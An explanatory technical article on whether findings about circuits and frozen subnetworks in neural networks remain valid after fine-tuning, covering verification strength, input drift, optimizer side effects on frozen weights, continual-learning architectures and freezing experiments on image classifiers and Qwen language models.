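# Do verified properties of a subnetwork survive further training of the surrounding network?

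## What it means to verify a subnetwork, and what can happen to it afterwards

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient training sets the weights by measuring the network's error on a batch of examples, calculating which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moving every weight a small step that way, and repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn how it does something. Often they examine only part of it and establish by experiment or proof what that part does. If someone then trains the network further, the finding may no longer be true.

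Most deployed language models go through continued training or fine-tuning, whereas most research on their internal mechanisms looks at one checkpoint from the end of pre-training (the long initial run on general text), as Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. It is easy to assume, without noticing, that a finding from one checkpoint holds for the next, because the new checkpoint has the same architecture and layer numbering, it usually behaves much like the old one, and repeating the analysis takes time.

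The assumption matters most when people want to act on the finding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) includes among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their internal mechanisms to change behaviour. Tools for either purpose typically target specific places inside a network, and an update can change what happens there.

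### Parts of a network, and ways of training it further

Fine-tuning is further gradient training of an already trained network, usually on narrower data, such as medical questions. It can update every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves an original weight matrix W in place and learns a small addition BA, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold about 65,000 between them. Adding BA changes the layer's output even though the stored W stays the same. Engineers can also freeze some weights, which means holding them at fixed values while training the others.

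Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks process each position separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because components add their outputs to the stream, any component can influence any later one, even many layers away. Changing one component can therefore affect another that was not itself changed.

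A subnetwork is any chosen subset of a network's weights or units. A subnetwork, together with its connections, is called a circuit when there is evidence that it carries out an identifiable task. This distinction follows *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software toolkit for finding subnetworks.

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads, which do roughly three things. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that signal on and suppress attention to the repeated name. The last group, called name movers, copy the remaining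 name to the output.

### Behavioural tests, causal evidence and proof

A verified property is a supported statement about a subnetwork for a stated set of inputs. The support can have one of three strengths.

The weakest form of verification is a behavioural test, in which researchers run the network on many prompts and score the answers. On 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This is good evidence about the network's behaviour but almost none about the 26 heads, because the network could get the same score using entirely different heads. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the model's internal activations, but it only finds correlations. It can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source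 of hypotheses.

Causal evidence requires an intervention. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites a component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average, and observes the effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes what varies between sentences (which name) and keeps what is constant (that a name belongs there).

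Activation patching is more targeted, because the replacement value comes from another run of the model, or from another model. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple case with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and save the internal activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position insert the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run.

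If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere.

The direction of an activation patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying activations from a good run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a good run tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that responds only when both A and B are active. Restoring A alone then has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour and corrupting A alone has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore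 miss part of a circuit.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they usually summarise the evidence as a faithfulness score, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the common form

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

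where m is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer, G is the full model, C is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled too. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty baseline. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the baseline. The full model's gap was 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, which gives 87%.

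The 87% score is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-scored the same circuit and found that disabling individual connections instead of whole components pushed the median score well above 100%. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but was far off on many individual prompts. A high score also doesn't mean that the model can only produce the answer through that circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, did the copying instead.

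The circuit may not be specific to its task either. Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani compared disabling a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks with disabling the circuits of other tasks. Disabling the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more under one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more under another. Much of what these circuits contain appears to be general-purpose. Causal evidence is still far better than a behavioural test for supporting statements about parts of a network, but "this circuit does the task" is usually shorthand for a narrower result.

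Formal proof is the strongest support because it covers every input in a stated set, not just a sample. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves minimum accuracies for very small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each proof includes a mathematical argument that a certain procedure, applied to the weights of any model of this design, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. It also includes a record of running that procedure on one model's weights. Trying all 16.8 million inputs gives the exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% over 151 trained models. A shorter proof that draws on an understanding of the mechanism needs about four million times less computation but guarantees only 95.3%, and the most compact proofs guarantee far less. For circuits specifically,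 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves agreement between a circuit and its parent network over whole regions of inputs, though only in small vision models.

### Every finding belongs to some inputs and some weights

Patching results support claims only about the prompts used in the experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda state. This limit matters even within a single task. Rai and colleagues built variants of four standard tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, then checked whether the circuit found on one variant explained the model's behavior on another. In 43 of 136 pairs, each variant's circuit explained the model's behavior on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on first items and 0.27 on eighth items.

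A circuit can also work on inputs where it was expected to fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the indirect-object circuit kept working on prompt variants that, by the published description of its algorithm, it should have been unable to solve, and that it did better than the full model. So it is hard to predict from the description alone which inputs a finding holds for. Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty because people usually fine-tune a model to use it on a different mix of inputs.

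The dependence on weights is stricter. Every behavioural score and every patching result comes from running one checkpoint. Proofs carried out after training have the same limit. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) states that such verification "certifies one parameter setting at a time". In the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the mathematical argument holds for any weights, so it remains valid after any update that leaves the architecture unchanged. The guaranteed accuracy applies only to the original weights, so researchers have to run the procedure again on the new ones and may get a worse result. Behavioural and causal evidence has no part that carries over in this way. Researchers can reuse the prompts and the method, but they have to collect all the results again.

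### Five outcomes of further training

A subnetwork is like a small function inside a larger one. Earlier components supply its inputs, its own weights turn them into an output, and later components read that output. Training can change any of the three, which gives five distinct outcomes. The last column of the table covers the old behavioural test on the old prompts, which is the check people are most likely to run.

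| Outcome | What has changed | Does the old test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing that matters on the stated inputs | The test passes, correctly |
| Internal drift | The part's own computation: the same inputs now give different outputs | Only if answers change and nothing compensates |
| Input drift | The values that reach the part | Only if answers change and nothing compensates |
| Repurposing | The part has a new role, with or without the old one | Loss of the old role, sometimes; the new role, no |
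| Disuse | The part still works, but the model no longer relies on it | Not if another route gives the same answers |

A subnetwork can count as intact even if its weights change, as long as it still computes the same function on the inputs in question, which is what people care about for most purposes.

Other parts of a network can compensate when one part changes, which is the main reason a passing test proves little about any single part. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, through 300 billion tokens of pre-training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which had been completing sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday", lost that function late in training just as a head in layer 11 gained more of it.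 Task performance stayed roughly stable throughout, so a test of the model's answers would have missed these changes. The measurements do not show whether the heads' own weights changed or their inputs did.

The same study supplies the best argument for carrying findings forward. Although individual heads started and stopped contributing to the indirect-object task, the overall algorithm remained recognisable at every checkpoint examined after it had formed. For example, the model still copied the name that was not repeated, even after a head that had done the copying stopped doing so. Less specific findings may therefore last longer. The evidence covers only simple tasks, one family of models and pre-training, and Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks could behave differently.

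Input drift can still affect a frozen subnetwork. If trainable components feed into it, its inputs can change during further training, and *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) explicitly states that freezing the weights alone then fails to preserve the subnetwork's performance. Comparing the subnetwork's weights before and after training would not reveal the problem, because they are identical. Testing it in isolation on stored copies of its old inputs would also miss the problem, so the test has to run inside the updated network.

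Repurposing is also hard to see, because the old test does not contain the prompts that would reveal it. Components can have several roles even before any update. Researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated patterns in text, but in the indirect-object circuit these heads supply information about the position of the repeated name. Someone who had studied them only on repeated patterns would have missed this role. Fine-tuning may also create mechanisms that no earlier inspection could have found. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) predicts the circuit that Mistral-7B, a mid-sized language model, will use for the indirect-object task after fine-tuning. It reports that this circuit contains mechanisms absent from the base model's weights, because the base model has not yet fully acquired the ability.

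After further training, the old test can pass even if the model no longer uses the original circuit. GPT-2's backup heads show that a model can have a second route to the same answer, and training might shift the computation to that route. The test can also fail while the circuit still works, because fine-tuning might change only what later layers do with its output, so a failure doesn't prove that training destroyed the circuit. Ablating the circuit in the updated model helps, but doesn't fully settle whether the model still uses it. If performance doesn't drop, the model may have stopped using the circuit, or it may still use it and have a backup that compensates when it is removed.

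## When freezing weights guarantees the same computation, and when it does not

Freezing a subnetwork is the obvious way to protect a finding about it. Whether it works depends on what the finding is about. To see why, split the network into three. Call the frozen subnetwork g. Let h be everything upstream, which turns the network's input x into the values g receives. Let r be the reader, meaning everything downstream that turns g's output into the network's output. The network computes

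f(x) = r(g(h(x))).

In most real networks r also receives values that bypass g, which gives training more ways to alter the final output.

Freezing g fixes the function it computes, so g(u) is the same before and after training for any input vector u. But training can change h, so g(h(x)) can change for a given x. Training can also change r, so the same value of g(h(x)) can affect the output differently.

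Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing*, point out that frozen weights, which the optimiser doesn't update, still take part in the forward pass, which computes the output, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The backward pass matters here because some of the training signal reaches h through g. Backpropagation multiplies that signal by g's own sensitivities, so it tends to push h in directions that change g's output, and the resulting input drift is not random noise.

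Suppose training changes h(x) by a small amount δ(x). To first order, g's output changes by

J(h(x)) · δ(x),

where J is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of rates at which each output of g responds to each of its inputs. A large drift in a direction that J maps to zero does almost nothing, while a small drift in a sensitive direction can matter a lot. For changes of any size there is the Lipschitz bound

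‖g(h(x) + δ(x)) − g(h(x))‖ ≤ L‖δ(x)‖,

where L is a limit on how much g can stretch the distance between two inputs. Because g is frozen, L needs calculating only once. The usual calculation multiplies one factor per layer, however, so for a deep subnetwork the bound can be far larger than any change that actually occurs.

### A frozen AND unit

A frozen unit that computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, computes AND if h1 and h2 are bits. Suppose the upstream part originally passes two input bits along unchanged, and further training then scales h1 by 1.5.

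| Input bits | Unit's output before | Unit's output after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |

The unit now outputs 0.5 on (1, 0), where it used to output 0, although its own weights have not changed. The statement "this unit computes AND whenever it receives bits" is still true, but it no longer covers the unit's inputs, because the unit now receives 1.5, which is not a bit. The proof would still apply if training were guaranteed to keep the inputs inside the set it covers.

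The first-order formula is exact on (1, 1), where both sensitivities are 1 and a rise of 0.5 in h1 raises the output by 0.5. The Lipschitz bound, with L = √2, allows a change of up to 0.71. The first-order formula is unreliable on (1, 0) because the sum h1 + h2 − 1 starts at zero, where the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. Software that uses a slope of 0 there would predict no change. The unit is at this threshold on two of its four inputs, so the first-order estimate is least reliable on the inputs where the AND is easiest to break.

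The effect of the error depends on the reader's cutoff. A reader that returns "yes" when the unit's output exceeds 0.75 still gets all four cases right. A reader with a cutoff of 0.25 also got all four right before training, but now gets (1, 0) wrong.

Training only the reader, with the upstream part fixed, can change how the unit's output affects the network. For example, the reader might multiply the unit's output by 2 and add the result to the score for "grant access". If training changes that weight to −2, the unit still outputs exactly 1 on (1, 1) and passes every test of the unit alone, but that output now lowers the score instead of raising it. The unit still computes AND, but the claim that it makes the network grant access when both conditions hold is now false.

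### Conditions for exact preservation

The frozen part gives the same output on every input x, including inputs nobody has tested, if the first three of these conditions hold:

1. The weights and biases that the part actually uses stay at the same values.
2. No path leads from a trainable weight into the part.
3. Any normalisation inside the part or on the way into it stays fixed, including learned gains and stored statistics.
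4. If the claim concerns the network's behaviour, the reader stays fixed as well.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Training that leaves a path open may still do no damage, but we would have to measure the effect to know. The fourth condition is very demanding. If nothing between the subnetwork and the output changes, and nothing that bypasses the subnetwork changes, the network's answers on the old inputs can't change. A network that has to learn something new about those inputs therefore needs a separate output for it.

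Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, prove that the first three conditions are enough for a fine-tuning method they call DEFT. The method ranks neurons by the size of their contribution and freezes the strongest as a core. It then sets every weight from a trainable neuron into a core neuron to zero and holds those zeros fixed. Weights in the other direction remain, so new computation can reuse the core's outputs. The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

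- The network's input does not depend on training.
- Suppose the core neurons in one layer give the same outputs as before. A core neuron in the next layer receives those outputs through frozen weights, so this contribution is the same.
- It receives the trainable neurons' outputs through weights of zero, so this contribution is zero however much those neurons change.
- Its output is therefore the same as before, and the argument repeats one layer up.

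The guarantee starts only after the cut, and the cut disturbs the core. At each layer, Mobahi and Bartlett bound the initial disturbance to the core's input by the number of trainable neurons in the layer below multiplied by the threshold that separates them from the core. They bound a kind of average over a simplified model of the inputs, so the disturbance on a single input can be larger. Anyone who verified the core in the original network would have to verify it again after the cut, but the second result would then hold throughout training.

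### Freezing from the input up, and freezing in the middle

Freezing every layer from the input up to some depth meets the first three conditions without any cutting, as long as the freeze includes normalisation. Nothing trainable lies upstream of a part inside the frozen layers. This holds for transformers too, because attention only uses values from layers below. The freeze also has to include the token embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. GPT-2 and some other models use the same matrix for this table and to compute the final scores over possible next tokens, so training the output layer of such a model also changes its token embedding.

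*Growing Transformers* (Bochkov, 2025) builds language models this way. It fixes the token embedding, trains three blocks and freezes them, then adds new blocks on top three at a time, training only the new blocks and the output layer. A circuit in the first three blocks would compute exactly the same thing in the finished nine-block model, although a different part of the model would use its output. The finished model's final training perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 4.12, compared with 3.71 when all nine blocks were trained together above the same fixed embedding. Each figure comes from a single run.

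Freezing a part in the middle of a transformer is different, because the residual stream carries changes into it. *What Should We Freeze?* writes out the calculation for one frozen MLP unit. In slightly simplified notation, the unit's value before its activation function is

a = s · Σⱼ wⱼ γⱼ zⱼ.

The wⱼ are the unit's frozen weights, and the zⱼ are the residual stream values after the attention step in the unit's block. The γⱼ are the learned gains of the normalisation step, and s is one divided by the root mean square of the zⱼ. Training can change everything on the right-hand side except the wⱼ.

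The factor s can change a frozen unit's input even when the unit has zero weight on every number that changed. Suppose a stream has only two numbers, 3 and 4, with gains of 1, and a frozen unit has weight 1 on the first number and 0 on the second. The root mean square is about 3.54, so the unit's input is 3/3.54, or about 0.85. If training elsewhere changes the 4 to an 8, the root mean square rises to about 6.04 and the unit's input falls by about 40%, to about 0.50.

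A frozen unit's output can also drift because the outputs of other frozen units have changed. In one decomposition in *What Should We Freeze?*, this accounted for about a quarter of the measured drift.

Cutting connections, as DEFT does, is much harder here. Mobahi and Bartlett's proof assumes that no identity connection (a route that adds a value unchanged to a later layer) carries a trainable neuron's output into the core. Plain layer-by-layer networks always satisfy this assumption, but residual connections can violate it. In a transformer, keeping trainable components from changing the directions that a frozen part uses wouldn't be enough, because changes in other directions still alter s. Protecting a middle part exactly is therefore nearly equivalent to freezing everything below it.

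### How supposedly frozen weights change anyway

All of this assumes that frozen weights do not change. Engineers often freeze weights by gradient masking, which multiplies the chosen gradients by zero before the optimiser takes its step. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, optimisers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step for one whose gradient is zero, according to its documentation.

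That step can move the weight if the optimiser has momentum. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them in each update. In a worked example from a PyTorch forum thread, *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, a frozen weight moves from −2.6148 to −3.1908 on a gradient of zero. Removing the gradient altogether stopped the movement. The example exaggerates the effect because it uses a learning rate of 1 and follows an artificial gradient of 1,000. Momentum also fades, and a new optimiser that masks from its first step never builds any up for the masked weights, so the problem mostly arises when someone freezes weights partway through a run.

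Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero at every step of training, to discourage large values. The AdamW optimiser subtracts the learning rate times a decay coefficient times the weight, whatever the gradient is, so a weight still shrinks when its gradient is masked. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.01, it loses a millionth of its value per step, or almost 10% over 100,000 steps. The weight can shrink much faster if the optimiser adds the decay term to the gradient after masking. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so when the decay term is the only gradient left, Adam scales it up to a step of nearly the full learning rate. A weight of 0.05 could then lose half its value within a few hundred steps.

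The simplest remedy is to leave frozen weights out of the optimiser's list, which a user in the forum thread suggests as the safest choice. This doesn't work when only some entries of a matrix are frozen, because PyTorch optimisers handle whole tensors. The experiments in *What Should We Freeze?* used masks that block the entire update, including weight decay, and restored saved values after each step where necessary. A comparison before and after training confirmed that the frozen entries were bit-for-bit identical.

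Batch normalisation can change a frozen part's output without changing any trained weight. It normalises each unit's input using a stored mean and variance. In PyTorch, a batch-normalisation layer in training mode updates these stored values during the forward pass, even if its weights receive no gradients. Suppose a frozen unit computes 3 before normalisation, and the stored mean and standard deviation are 2 and 1. The normalised value is 1, and a ReLU passes it on unchanged. If the new data moves the stored mean to 4, the normalised value is −1 and the ReLU outputs 0.

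Mobahi and Bartlett handle this by restoring the original statistics and output layer before they test the old task, and by disconnecting that layer from the trainable neurons. This is a fair way to measure whether the old computation is still available in the weights, but not how the network performs on old inputs as fine-tuning leaves it. Most language models use normalisation with no stored averages, so they avoid this particular problem, but their normalisation gains may still be trainable.

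Checking the stored weights can be misleading when a network uses adapters, such as LoRA's small addition BA. Comparing copies of the original matrix W from before and after LoRA training shows no difference, even though training B and A has changed what the layer computes. Merging the adapter then overwrites W with W + BA, so the comparison fails, although merging itself changes the layer's function only by rounding error. A useful check has to compare the weights as the network runs them, adapters included. Bochkov's longer experiment includes stages in which the original weights of the old blocks stay frozen but adapters train in every layer, and the final evaluation uses the merged model.

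### Architectures that meet the conditions by design

Researchers in continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, built several architectures around these conditions between 2016 and 2018. The three best-known preserve old computations by reserving capacity for them, each in a different way.

*Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) presents the most direct design. Each new task gets its own complete network, called a column, and all the old columns stay frozen. Extra connections carry features from old columns into the new one but never the other way. Each column also has its own output, so an old column meets all four conditions when it runs its own task. On Atari games, this isolation didn't make new tasks harder to learn. The average score relative to training from scratch was 132% for two-column networks and 133% for ordinary fine-tuning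 of the whole network. One drawback is that every task adds roughly another network's worth of weights, although Rusu and colleagues found that the networks used only a fraction of the added capacity. Another is that the user has to know which task an input belongs to in order to choose the column.

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fit several tasks into a network of nearly constant size. After training on the first task, they set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, retrain the remaining weights briefly, and then fix them. The second task trains the weights that were set to zero, and the process repeats. They also fix the biases and the batch-normalisation gains, biases and running averages after the first round. The new weights feed into units that the old task uses, so the combined network breaks the second condition. To run an old task, PackNet applies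 a stored mask that sets all weights trained later back to zero, which restores the old network exactly.

PackNet preserves the pruned network, which is slightly less accurate than the original. For an image classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset, the error rate rose from 28.42% to 29.33% after pruning half the weights, and to 30.87% after pruning three quarters. A finding about the original classifier would need checking again after pruning, just as it would after DEFT's cut. Each new task also leaves fewer free weights. If the first round frees half of them and each later round frees three quarters of those the latest task trained, the second task can train 50% of the weights, the third 37.5% and the fourth about 28%. The network also can't run all its tasks at once, because each needs a different mask.

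Hard attention to the task, usually shortened to HAT, learns which units to reserve. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, give each task a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every unit, and training pushes these values towards the two extremes. The network multiplies each unit's output by its mask value. When a later task trains, the method multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i by

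1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ),

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest mask values the two units had on any earlier task. A weight therefore freezes only if earlier tasks used the units at both ends. This is enough if the masks are exactly 0 or 1. A weight from an unused unit into a used one can still change, but the old task's mask multiplies the unused unit's output by zero. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) makes the same point: units with a mask value of zero can change freely without affecting the old task's masked output.

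HAT's protection is slightly inexact because its masks are not fully binary. Serrà and colleagues present intermediate mask values as an option, since they let later tasks reuse old weights but cause some forgetting. They compared methods on eight image datasets at equal network size, using a score where 0 matches training on all tasks together and −1 matches guessing. HAT scored −0.06 and progressive networks scored −0.11. Progressive networks cannot forget, so they scored below 0 only because they learned each task less well with a fixed share of the weights.

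HAT can run short of trainable weights when it learns a long sequence of tasks. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, used it to train a small network on 50 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order. By about the eighth task, HAT had used nearly all its trainable weights, and average accuracy then dropped sharply. Their settings put relatively little pressure on HAT to save capacity, because they wanted to study a full network. Their own method allows very slight changes to the weights used for earlier tasks. Over 20 tasks, it raised average accuracy from 68% to 80%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 15 percentage points after the network had learned them, compared with 0.1 points under HAT.

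However, HAT did not always protect old tasks. When Wang, Bo and colleagues used it in ResNet-18, a common image network, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 46 points on average, not much less than the 54 points for ordinary fine-tuning. They don't explain the drop. Weight decay can't be the cause, because they had turned it off, describing it as incompatible with HAT. ResNet-18 has both batch normalisation and residual connections, and either could break the conditions for exact preservation, but nobody has yet tested their effects separately in this experiment.

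## Experiments that freeze part of a network and train the rest

A frozen part may stop doing its old job because the wrong neurons were frozen or because the neurons' inputs changed. Aguilar's *What Should We Freeze?* (September 2026) separates these causes in a small image classifier by freezing the same neurons twice, once with the paths from trainable neurons into them cut and once with those paths open. In transformers the paths stay open, so there the study tests a different way of choosing what to freeze. Aguilar calls the combined approach Guarded Freezing.

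### The same core with its incoming paths cut or open

The classifier is VGG-8, a network without residual connections. It first learns to recognise 20 kinds of object from CIFAR-100 images, then learns to recognise the ten digits from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Random guessing would score 5% on the 20 object classes.

Mobahi and Bartlett designed this transfer to test DEFT. Among their baselines, training the whole network scored 94.1% on digits but only 7.5% on the old classes, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, did no better. Training only a new output layer scored 36.1% on digits and 63.1% on the old classes. DEFT scored 89.8% on digits and 52.1% on the old classes.

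Another of their baselines froze every convolution kernel and trained only the biases, the new output layer, and the learned scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. Old-task accuracy fell to 5.4%, about what guessing would give, even though they restored the old output layer and the stored normalisation statistics for the test. The loss therefore came from changes to the scales, shifts and biases.

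To choose a core, Aguilar starts from a quantity that Mobahi and Bartlett call capacity. For neuron i it is

cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ · √E[ψᵢ²],

where wᵢ is the vector of the neuron's outgoing weights and ψᵢ is its activation. Capacity measures how large a signal the neuron sends on, not whether the task needs that signal. The score for choosing the core is removal-value,

Φᵢ = N cᵢ / (E − cᵢ),

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. This is roughly the neuron's capacity divided by the average capacity of the others in its layer. In a layer of four neurons with capacities 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 2.67, 1.71, 1.00 and 0.44. Within a layer, removal-value ranks neurons exactly as capacity does. Dividing by the rest of the layer puts different layers on a common scale, so a single threshold can serve the whole network.

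DEFT uses the same kind of ratio, but it prunes the network one step at a time and records each neuron's score at the step that removes it. The score therefore depends on which neurons are left at that step, whereas removal-value approximates the average over all possible removal orders.

The table gives old-task accuracy after the network has learned the digits, averaged over 20 transfers. Every version reached 80% to 82% on digits.

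| Frozen core | 40% frozen, paths open | 40% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths open | 70% frozen, paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.36% | 5.03% | 6.99% | 8.69% |
| DEFT | 6.21% | 13.88% | 5.08% | 52.11% |
| Removal-value | 6.67% | 18.54% | 5.58% | 57.33% |

With the paths open, every core ends up within three points of guessing, even with 70% of the neurons frozen. The frozen neurons keep their old weights but receive changed inputs, so they pass altered values to the next layer. Choosing the neurons carefully doesn't help, because a neuron with high removal-value made a large contribution to the old network that was useful only in combination with the inputs it used to receive. At 70% frozen, the removal-value core does slightly worse than the random one, but both are so close to guessing that the difference has little practical meaning.

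With the paths cut, the core's outputs on old inputs cannot change during training. If the test restores the old output layer and normalisation statistics, as Mobahi and Bartlett's does, old-task accuracy after training should therefore equal accuracy immediately after the cut, and any loss should come from the cut itself. The baseline that trains only a new output layer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so its old-task accuracy, 62.8% in Aguilar's repeat, is an estimate of accuracy before the cut. By that estimate, cutting the paths into the 70% removal-value core lowers old-task accuracy by about 5 points, compared with about 54 points for a random core of the same size.

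Isolation does so little for random cores because the cut removes signals that they need, and freezing then preserves a computation that no longer works. Mobahi and Bartlett's limit on the damage from the cut assumes that every neuron outside the core has low capacity, but a random core leaves many strong neurons outside. Even well-chosen cores suffer when they are small, since a 40% core loses the signals from the other 60% of the neurons. In a separate run with 55% frozen and the paths cut, the removal-value core kept 43.8% and the random core kept 5.4%.

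A low learning rate can protect the old task better than freezing does. "Gentle" fine-tuning, which freezes nothing but uses a twentieth of the learning rate, kept 32.56% on the old task while reaching 81% on digits. It kept more than any core with open paths, and more than the isolated 40% cores. Nobody ran the open cores at the gentle rate, so some of their loss on the old task may come from the higher learning rate.

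The evidence that cutting the paths has an effect is stronger than the evidence that removal-value outperforms DEFT. At 70% frozen, removal-value leads DEFT by 5.22 points, with a standard error of 0.51. Aguilar also tested transfer between two sets of CIFAR classes, comparing methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Removal-value cores beat random ones by 27 to 30 points on the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, but they led DEFT by only one or two points, which is too little to be sure of from five transfers.

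### Freezing weights in transformers

Cutting the paths into a frozen part is rarely practical in a transformer, because trainable components can reach it through the residual stream. Aguilar therefore scores each weight by how much damage a change to it would do elsewhere, and freezes the weights with the highest scores. The score is drift-value,

πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² · E[xⱼ²].

In a layer that computes y = Wx, changing the weight Wᵢⱼ by δ changes the output yᵢ by δxⱼ. The expected squared change is therefore proportional to E[xⱼ²], the average square of the weight's input. The factor rᵢ² measures how strongly a change in yᵢ carries through the activation function and the next set of weights. If two weights feed the same output and their inputs have average squares of 4 and 0.1, the first weight scores 40 times higher, so it is the one to freeze.

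Drift-value does not depend on the weight's current size. It assumes that updates are equally large for all weights and have independent signs, which roughly describes the updates made by optimisers such as Adam. Calculating it takes one forward pass over some text, with no labels or gradients.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, learns 150 facts about invented entities. The model sees each fact in four phrasings, then picks the answer to a new question from ten options. Retention is its worst accuracy across three standard multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing scores about 0.25. The selective runs freeze all attention weights and 35.2% of the weights in each feed-forward (MLP) matrix. The results are averages over nine runs.

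| What stays frozen | Retention | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and random feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the highest drift-values | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the highest Fisher scores | 0.511 | 0.989 |

Full fine-tuning lowers the model's score on its worst benchmark almost to chance. Freezing attention and the weights with the highest drift-values prevents about three quarters of that loss, and the model still learns nearly all the facts. Selecting weights by drift-value worked better than selecting the same number at random in all nine runs, by 0.076 on average.

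The 35.2% figure comes from rounding. Training often stores weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that adding a small update to a large weight can leave the weight unchanged. Aguilar estimates that ordinary bf16 training at this learning rate would discard typical updates to 35.2% of the model's feed-forward weights, so some weights may barely move even when nobody has frozen them. The main runs use a form of rounding that avoids this effect, so only the explicit freeze holds weights fixed.

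It is unclear whether drift-value is better than Fisher scores, an established measure that averages the squared gradient of the loss for each weight. Fisher scores led by 0.009 on Qwen3-1.7B, well below the 0.031 the study requires to count a difference, and the two measures were also too close to separate on five other models. On one of those five, Qwen2.5-1.5B, drift-value led by 0.043 when training ran four times as long, but recalculating the Fisher scores every 20 passes through the data removed that lead. Drift-value has the practical advantage of not needing gradients.

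All six models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, showed a benefit over random selection, but the amount varied. It was very roughly a third of the retention loss that remained after freezing attention. On SmolLM2-1.7B, where little loss remained, the benefit was 0.029, below the study's threshold.

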